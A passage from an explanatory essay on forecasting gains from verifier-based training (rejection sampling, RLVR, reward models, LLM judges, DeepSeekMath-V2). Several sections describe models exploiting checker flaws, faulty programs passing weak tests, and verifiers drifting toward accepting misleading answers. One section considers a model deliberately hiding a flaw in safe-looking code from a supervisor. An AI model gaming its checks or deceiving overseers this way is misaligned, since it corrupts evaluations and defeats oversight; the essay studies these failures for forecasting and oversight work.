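Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended. Human experts therefore wrote the formal versions of the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

Answer keys are weaker checkers because they ignore the reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five choices, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and STaR would then train on whatever reasoning came with it. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied answers made their models worse, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues decided against STaR's hints because, in early trials, a model given the answer more often wrote invalid reasoning that ended in it.

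The usual checker for programs is a set of tests, and a faulty program can pass if no test exposes the fault. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of different strength write programs for two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed the original ones. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong.

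This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the original HumanEval tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Iyengar's rates are shares of wrong programs, while the result above is a share of accepted programs. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, that the tests accept every correct program, and that Iyengar's rates apply. Out of 1,000 programs from the weak model, the tests accept 100 correct ones and about 14 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Out of 1,000 from the strong model, they accept 900 correct ones and 31 wrong ones, so only about 3% are wrong. The share is lower because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss more of the ones it does write.

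No amount of resampling will let a weak model match a strong one if the weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. A few exercises with poor tests caused most of the problem, so a developer could recover much of the loss by improving those tests.

Extra attempts can do harm. If a model needs many attempts before a program passes, the exercise is probably hard, and the program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, further sampling helps only while more than 80% of newly accepted programs are correct. When Stroebl and colleagues accounted for such harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

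The same errors enter the training data when developers use tests to select programs. These errors can also affect qualities that the tests don't measure. Programs that wrongly passed were less likely than correct programs to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length.

The main danger for a forecaster is that the same tests may both select the training data and score the successor. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen no problem if they had used the original HumanEval tests for both purposes. A forecast that the successor will pass more of those tests could then come true even if its programs improved much less than its score. To detect this, the forecaster needs a stricter set of tests that were not used in training.

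## Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same answer keys, test suites and proof checkers as rejection sampling, but it also learns from the answers that fail. Developers now rely on it heavily to improve reasoning, so a forecasting rule that failed for RLVR would be of little use for the next generation of models.

### How one update works

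Many versions of RLVR build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same problem with each other. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
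3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much any token's probability can influence one update.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If the model later gets 12 of 16 right, a correct answer's advantage falls to 0.25 and a wrong one's becomes −0.75. Each answer with the rarer outcome, whether correct or wrong, therefore has a stronger effect on training.

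If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a share p of the G answers in a group is correct, the positive advantages add up to G × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the formula for the gain from filtering.

The chance that a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers depends on how often the model solves the problem:

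| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that the group teaches something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts almost always wastes computing power early in training. It may become useful later, because the model samples each new batch after learning from earlier ones. Khatri and colleagues found that training reached higher final performance when they excluded uninformative groups from the calculation, and when they stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

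The update reinforces any answer the checker accepts, including answers that exploit a flaw in the checker. It doesn't require the model to judge anything, so the model's own verification skill can contribute only through the answers it writes, for instance when it finds and corrects a mistake before finishing.

### Sharpening or expansion

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that RLVR mostly makes models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models caught up and often overtook them when both got many attempts.

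Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pattern in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems, going through the set about 20 times. The table compares the base model with the version they trained with GRPO, on 500 MATH test problems and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder American competition.

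| Attempts per problem, k | MATH, base | MATH, trained | AIME, base | AIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

Average pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls because the two measures depend on different problems. For example, a base model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

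Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this implies. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model concentrate on fewer solutions and lose rare ones to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model could learn to solve some new problems during such a run and still end with a lower pass@256.

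The base model failed 265 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two training passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. After twenty passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

The losses are better established than the gains. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of getting no correct answer in one batch of 256 and a 63% chance of getting at least one in the next, so some "unsolved" problems would become "solved" without any training. Running an unchanged model twice should produce about as many apparent gains as losses. Luck alone therefore can't explain 152 losses against 38 gains, but it could explain many of the gains. Only three of the 38 had five or more correct answers. Chen and colleagues calculate that an unchanged model would show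 such a pattern on a given problem about 3% of the time, so among hundreds of problems, some would show it by chance. Sampling the base model another 256 times on each of the 265 problems would show how many it could already solve.

Their second experiment avoids this difficulty because it measures the total. They updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Subtracting the group average would have left no training signal in these groups, so they used a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which moves probability towards answers the model hasn't just tried. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A more practical version, which gave these problems the most weight, raised pass@256 on AIME from 53% to 63%, or from 16 problems to 19, and left the other three benchmarks within half a point of the base model. But a model can fail eight times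 on a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong about two times in three.

ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that much longer training expanded what a model could do. According to Khatri and colleagues, the project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model then used solution strategies that its base model had not shown.

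In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark. Whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve therefore seems to depend on the training data and the test as well as the method.

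Pass@1024 can rise a lot without the model learning a new way to solve problems. If training makes a strategy that worked once in 10,000 attempts work once in 100, pass@1024 on that problem goes from 10% to nearly 100%. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can by itself widen or narrow coverage. They also looked for new strategies by classifying 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, compared with 3.2 for the base model, but 13% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

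In chess, researchers can estimate a model's probability for every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally by RLVR on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. A move just below 5% would still appear at least once in 32 attempts about 80% of the time, so much of this is sharpening too.

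The effect of RLVR also depends on what the model has learned beforehand. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR at many points during pretraining. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, RLVR raised pass@1 on school mathematics but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied RLVR directly to the pretrained model, both rose. They call this expansion, but pass@32 can rise without the model solving any problem that was practically out of reach before, and they didn't test larger values of k. Some of the increase may also come from formatting, because RLVR rewarded the required answer format, while the base model had to infer it from eight examples in the prompt.

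The dispute matters to a forecaster because sampling a few hundred answers per problem will reveal which ones the base model solves once in 50 attempts, but not those it solves once in 10,000.

### Does the model get better at noticing errors?

Most of these experiments examine only models' answers. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also examined what happens inside a model. They used 13 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, saved at different stages of one RLVR run. For each checkpoint, they planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell whether a solution contained a mistake.

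Over the run, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a flawed solution a higher error score than a sound one, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of mistake. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes which answers the model gives, but not how it represents errors internally.

This would matter for the forecasting rule. If a model's ability to detect errors stays the same while its answers improve, training may be drawing on an ability that was there from the start, as the rule supposes. But the experiment doesn't establish this, for several reasons:

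- The earliest checkpoint comes from step 200 of the run. Any change during the first 200 steps, when the model may have learned quickly, is missing from the comparison.
- A probe shows that information about an error is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses it. Training could teach the model to act on a signal that it previously ignored, which would improve its verification skill without changing the probe's score.
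- In a follow-up with more examples, probes at the best layer of the network already scored 0.98, so they could hardly have improved.
- The planted mistakes were all arithmetic slips. The model may have learned to avoid other errors, such as misreading the question.
- Pass@1 rose by only 3.3 points. The probes' margin of error was about 0.04 either way, which could hide a small change.

To check the method, Bangera and Gupta trained similar probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. These probes scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate steps. Probes can therefore detect a large change, but they might still miss a small one in error detection. The rise in pass@256 is also hard to explain by sharpening alone, though it amounts to about three of 128 problems.

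A more direct test would have each checkpoint, including the model from before RLVR, accept or reject a fixed set of answers. That would measure verification skill in the same sense that the forecasting rule uses it.

### Which problems improve

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether anyone can predict which problems RLVR will improve. Most studies look at a single training run, so a failed prediction could mean that the predictor is poor or that the outcome is mostly luck. Duan collected 18 runs, most by different research groups, that each started from one of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger model, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Two of the eight were Duan's own and learned from another trained model instead of a checker.

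For most problems, Duan sampled 256 answers from the base model and 64 from each trained model. The main analysis covers competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. There were 156 such problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model. Duan tries to predict gain, the rise in the share of correct answers. Because the analysis excludes problems that the base model never solved, the study can't settle the dispute about expansion.

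To find out how predictable the gains are, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged each problem's gain within each half, and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. A standard formula then estimates how reliable the average over all the runs is:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of R is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with average gains that one could expect from any signal available before training. If the halves correlate at 0.65, for example, R is 0.79 and the ceiling is 0.89. Using only independent runs, Duan found ceilings of 0.89 for the DeepSeek model and 0.90 for the Qwen model. On 2025 and 2026 competition problems, the ceiling was 0.89 for both. Models trained by different groups with different methods therefore improved on many of the same problems.

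The two base models, however, improved on different problems. On 152 problems that each model solved at most half the time, their average gains correlated at only 0.25. An automatic checker can mark all these problems equally well, so checkability can't explain why the models improved on some and not others. Labels for visible features, such as topic, number of steps and need for a key insight, explained only 2% of the predictable variation in the DeepSeek model's gains.

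Duan then tested signals available before training. Some measure the likelihood the base model assigns to a correct solution written by a larger model from the same family. The table shows their rank correlations with average gain on the problems the larger model solved.

| Signal | DeepSeek base | Qwen base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average probability of a correct solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
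| Probability of the whole correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Squaring a signal's correlation and dividing by R gives the share of the explainable variation that the signal captures. For the DeepSeek model, the best signal captures 0.52² / 0.95², or 0.30. For the Qwen model, the figure is 0.24. Combining all the signals didn't help, which suggests that they overlap. The most useful signal measures whether a larger related model can solve a problem, rather than how close the base model is to solving it.

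The same signals captured 0.54 and 0.58 of the explainable variation when Duan used them to predict final accuracy, about twice as much as for gain. A forecaster who tested a signal only against the successor's final scores would greatly overestimate how well it predicts gain.

For the DeepSeek model, Duan also reports how well the base model's success rate alone predicts each outcome on problems of different difficulty:

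| Base model's success rate | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10–50% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Above 50% | 0.90 | −0.79 |

These figures also test one version of the generation-verification gap. With a perfect external checker, the gap on a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate, so its correlation with gain is the value in the last column with the sign reversed. The correlation is strong (0.79) on problems that the model usually solves. On problems that it solves less than half the time, the correlation is weak and negative, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that problems of middling difficulty gained the most.

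Duan did not ask the base models to judge answers to these problems, so the study doesn't show whether a model improves more where it can recognise a correct answer. The figures of 0.30 and 0.24 are low, so verification skill could still add a lot to the predictions. A fairly simple test would be to have each base model accept or reject its own answers to every problem, then calculate its true and false positive rates and check whether they predict gains beyond what success rates and solution probabilities already predict.

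The best predictor Duan found of a new run's gains was the gains of an existing run from a different family. The average correlation was 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals. An existing run beat the best signal from the base model in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger model's success rate in 16. Part of this advantage arose because both runs' gains were calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's success rate. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, but existing runs were still the best predictor.

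This method works well for a developer training a base model it has trained before. It helps much less with a new one, because the two base models in the study shared so little. A company's next release often starts from a new base model, so outsiders have no earlier run from that model to consult.

Average gains are also easier to predict than the gains in a single run. Among the independent runs, the shared component accounted for 28% of the variation in one run's gains for the DeepSeek model and 36% for the Qwen model. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, and most of the rest was specific to the run. Both base models are small by current standards, and the problems are all competition mathematics. Gains may be easier or harder to predict for a frontier model that trains for much longer on many kinds of task.

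### Pass@k and pretraining loss as predictors

Bansal and colleagues propose a much simpler forecast that takes little compute: using a base model's pass@k to predict whether RLVR will work. On tests of both school and competition mathematics, they found that models with higher pass@k before RLVR generally had higher pass@k after it.

The plot, however, compares levels of performance, not gains. Most of its points come from successive stages of the same pretraining run, so the pattern would appear even if every model gained the same amount, as long as later models started and finished higher. The paper's other results show that a higher level does not always bring a larger gain. A four-billion-parameter model was better at competition problems than the one-billion-parameter model, both before and after RLVR, but it gained no more from the training. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematics-heavy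 text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

Very weak models could also gain a lot. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, the small model solved about 2% of school problems on the first attempt, and RLVR raised this to about 18%. But between four and ten billion tokens, some repeated RLVR runs failed to improve the model, and the reported figures come from the runs that worked. For a model at that stage, pass@k might be more useful for estimating the risk of failure than for estimating the size of the gain.

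Shen and colleagues predicted results after RLVR from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (or, in their chess experiments, held-out games). They combined different amounts of pretraining and RLVR in 36 ways and fitted a straight line to each run:

score = reference score + slope × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here C is the computing power used for RLVR and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds a number of points equal to the slope.

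Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RLVR. The rank correlation between loss and score rose in magnitude from 0.93 to 0.99 as the reference amount of RLVR increased. Here again, loss predicts the level of a model's performance. The slope, which measures how quickly a model gains, instead correlated with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, at 0.84. Model size mattered less, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' comparison of the one- and four-billion-parameter models.

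Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The fits cover puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because a model that already solves nearly everything has a flat slope however much it has learned. Pretraining loss is also a single figure for the whole model. It can help rank base models trained on similar data, but it can't show whether a given model will improve more at geometry or algebra. Developers rarely publish it, and losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

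### Forecasting a whole run

A developer who has already started training can extend the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the following formula to average accuracy during RLVR:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises. With B = 1.7, the model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 91% at four times C_mid.

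They tested the formula on a model with eight billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training, leaving out the first 1,500 because accuracy rises very quickly at the start, and then trained for another 50,000. Accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems closely followed the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A similar forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, was also accurate.

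The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law predicted 74%, while their own formula still gave 64.5%. Repeating a smaller run three times changed the estimated ceiling by at most 1.5 points either way.

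The forecast is impressive, but it needs data from the first half of the training run, so it predicts the second half of that run and not what a new model will do. Details of the training method can also change the ceiling, so an outsider who doesn't know the method can't calculate the ceiling from the base model alone. In one experiment, computing the network's final step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit.

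Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, instead made forecasts from smaller models to larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics and modelled the error rate L as

log L = −k log C + E

The constant k describes how efficiently a model learns, and E sets its starting point. If k is 0.1, a tenfold increase in computing power reduces errors by about 21%. Larger models had a higher k, but k rose more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the models up to that size predicted k well for the 72-billion-parameter model.

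Because k reflects the share of errors eliminated, not the gain in points, this does not necessarily conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that a larger model gained no more than a smaller one. For example, a model whose error rate falls from 40% to 30% eliminates 25% of its errors and gains 10 points, while one whose error rate falls from 60% to 48% eliminates 20% and gains 12 points.

Tan and colleagues also tested their models on subjects outside the training data. The models improved on both easy and hard mathematics tests, but they barely improved at programming and science, and larger models got worse at a type of logic puzzle. Programs and solutions to logic puzzles are easy to check, so checkability seems to help only if the developer trains on the task, or on one similar enough for the improvement to carry over.

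Most RLVR runs stop before accuracy levels off, which makes the shape of the curve hard to determine. Cheng and colleagues fitted both Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve and the straight line to the first 200 training steps of two runs. Both fitted almost perfectly, because a short stretch of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. They then continued each run to step 350, almost doubling the computation used. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, so the S-shaped curve did better and the straight line overestimated its improvement.

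A good fit to past results therefore does little to help predict whether progress is about to slow. The forecasts were also more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning, and more reliable for average scores than for individual benchmarks. Neither formula allows for a plateau followed by a sudden jump, which researchers have seen on some problems during RLVR.

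## Tasks without an answer key

No program can reliably mark an essay, a research plan or a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. People can, but they are too slow to mark every answer that reinforcement learning generates, so developers who want to train on such work usually need a model to supply the reward. That model's skill at verification should matter most on these tasks, because no external checker corrects its mistakes.

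### Reward models and rubrics

A reward model is a network that learns to predict people's judgements and then replaces them during training. Building and using one takes three steps:

1. People see pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a network, often starting from a pretrained language model, to give each answer a score that fits those choices.
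3. The generator trains by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.

The usual formula for the second step turns the difference between two scores into the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a one-point lead in score means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Some reward models score each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer, which gives more information about where the generator went wrong.

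A model can also make the comparisons in the first step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that this greatly reduces the cost, but that model judges tend to favour their own writing and to be influenced by the order of the answers.

A developer who uses a rubric doesn't have to train a verifier. The developer writes down what a good answer must do, a model marks each answer against every criterion, and a weighted average of the marks becomes the reward. The developer can fix a bad rubric by editing it, whereas fixing a bad reward model takes new comparisons and more training. But the rewards will be poor if the criteria are poor or the model applies them badly.

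### More computation for each verdict

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tried to get better verdicts from a model without training it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025, score pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. In each pair, one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. Three changes made Gemini more likely to give the successful attempt the higher score:

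- **Finer scores.** A model judge normally writes down the mark it considers most probable. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that is 60% inclined towards a 4 and 40% towards a 5 gives a 4.4. Increasing the number of possible marks to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- **Repetition.** Averaging 16 verdicts instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to just over 77%.
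- **Separate criteria.** Gemini judged whether an attempt met the specification, produced the right output and ran without errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75–76%, and averaging them gave 78.3%.

These gains are real but small. Repetition is also limited because it averages out random variation but not bias. If Gemini overrates tidy-looking work, averaging sixteen of its ratings won't correct the error.

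In one example, finer scores helped Gemini pick the better of two attempts more often. Both attempts sped up a slow database query, but only one properly checked that the new query returned the same results. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, Gemini tied the two attempts in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the right one in the other 12. With 20 levels and weighted averages, there were no ties, and it preferred the right one in 77 trials. A fair baseline for that 77 is about 56, the number of correct choices expected if coin tosses had broken the original ties.

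Better verdicts help select better work. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt. When Gemini chose among five attempts, the figure rose to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, it achieved 25% when choosing among attempts by three different models.

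Both benchmarks have an external check of success, which let Kwok and colleagues measure accuracy. Their results show how well a model can stand in for a set of tests, but work that no test covers may be harder to judge. They also trained Qwen3-8B on MATH problems, adding Gemini-style scores for the reasoning to the usual reward from the answer key. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. The scores can help when every answer in a group is wrong, because the answer key then provides no training signal. But the answer key still supplied part of the reward, so the experiment doesn't show what the scores would achieve alone.

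### A verifier that trains alongside the generator

Reward models and rubrics can stay fixed while the generator improves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, kept training the verifier as well. They wanted a model that could prove theorems in ordinary mathematical language, where an answer key is of little use. Many of these problems have no final answer, and faulty reasoning can lead to a correct one. Existing models were also poor judges of proofs and often approved ones with obvious logical flaws. Shao and colleagues describe this as the lack of a generation-verification gap, and they set out to create one:

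1. **Collect expert grades.** They gathered 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. **Train the verifier.** It writes an analysis of a proof and then gives a grade. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.
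3. **Check the verifier's reasons.** The verifier could earn a full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason. Experts therefore graded some of its analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the flaws it described were real. The verifier's reward now also depended on the meta-verifier's score.
4. **Train the generator.** The generator writes a proof and then grades its own work. The verifier's opinion of both determines the reward.
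5. **Label harder proofs automatically.** The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier confirms or dismisses the flaws it reports. A proof gets the lowest grade that any analysis gave it, provided enough of those analyses hold up. It gets full marks if no reported flaw survives. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts, and use the rest to train the next verifier.

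The generator's reward in the fourth step is

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-analysis

Here, accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two grades. If the written self-analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's grade for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
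| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof has failed, the generator gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success, as long as the verifier detects the failure.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed the proofs. For these contests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed every check, for up to 16 rounds.

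It is unclear how much of this success came from the verifier, because Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison with a generator trained without it. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, proofs improved when the generator revised them in response to its own criticism, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. But the final verifier scored those proofs, and the generator had been trained to satisfy similar verifiers. The contest results are stronger evidence that the model can judge proofs. Its proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and it typically identified the real flaws in its work on the unsolved ones.

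As in Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiments, the starting gap was not a fixed limit. If the gap was missing at first, as Shao and colleagues say, a forecaster who measured it would have predicted little improvement in proof-writing. Expert grades took the place of an answer key until the last two rounds, when automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. For tasks like this, a forecaster should ask whether a model can already judge answers and whether people can teach it to.

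### Is checking easier than doing?

The automatic labelling assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, and that enough searching will find any flaw that exists. Both assumptions rest on the common belief that checking work is easier than doing it.

The belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes partly from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts think that some of these problems are hard to solve. But because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, this doesn't show that checking is easier in general.

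For some tasks, checking an answer is much harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the result may have to factor it to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes.

People who expect checking to be easier in practice reply that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible answer. A supervisor who asks for a program that stops can reject any that is too obscure and ask for a simpler one, or require a proof with it. A checker can also redo the task and compare the results, so checking a yes-or-no answer doesn't have to be harder than producing it. Zhou and colleagues found that model verifiers often work this way. However, a model that only repeats the task has little advantage as a judge.

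Rejecting obscure answers works less well if someone chooses the answers to deceive. A harmful program can look simple and safe, and the checker has to search all of it for what may be a single hidden flaw. A second model could look for the flaw and explain it to the supervisor, since a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even if finding it took great skill.

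The remaining difficulty is confirming that no flaws exist. A supervisor can fix every flaw a model reports and still not know whether others remain. Few failures of this approach are known, but that is weak evidence that failures are rare, because nobody would have noticed a good enough deception.

Rejecting anything obscure during training amounts to using a very strict verifier, which can work well on hard problems if the developer can generate enough samples. The successor should then improve most at work that it can clearly show to be good, such as a proof with every step spelled out. The method helps much less with a research plan that may take years to produce results, because clear writing can't show in advance whether the plan is a good idea.

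### How training weakens a verifier

A verifier can face misleading answers even when the generator isn't trying to deceive anyone, because training makes whatever the verifier accepts more common. Pan and colleagues explain why this is hard for a reward model. It learns from a limited set of answers, while the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. As the generator changes, its text becomes less like the reward model's training data, and the scores become less reliable.

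Suppose that 30% of a generator's answers are correct, 69% have ordinary flaws, and 1% are wrong in a way that the verifier never notices. The verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers and 5% of those with ordinary flaws. Its false positive rate on today's answers is about 6%, which looks excellent. If every round of training perfectly reproduces the accepted answers, and the acceptance rates for each kind of answer stay the same, the results are:

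| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers the verifier never catches | Answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| 1 | 84% | 4% | 72% |
| 2 | 94% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% | 82% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 85% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% | 95% |

After two rounds, the generator is far better, but the verifier's false positive rate has risen from 6% to 86% because nearly all the mistakes it could catch are gone. Accuracy then falls while the acceptance rate, which the developer can see without consulting an expert, keeps rising. He, Zuo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on majority votes.

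The long decline in this example occurs because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers but none of the misleading ones. If it accepted every correct answer, the share of misleading answers would level off at about 3%. So a verifier that rejects too many correct answers can also push a generator towards misleading answers that the verifier accepts.

Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't solve this problem, since it would approve the misleading answers every time. DeepSeekMath-V2 takes a more promising approach by retraining the verifier on the generator's latest proofs, but this can correct only the mistakes that repeated checking or an expert eventually finds.

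A forecaster can get some warning of a verifier's limits before training starts. The generator could produce several hundred answers to each question, and experts could then examine the few that the verifier rates highest. Those answers are more like what the successor will produce than a random sample is, so the verifier's accuracy on them better predicts how much the model can still improve by training with it.

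### Research judgement as a test

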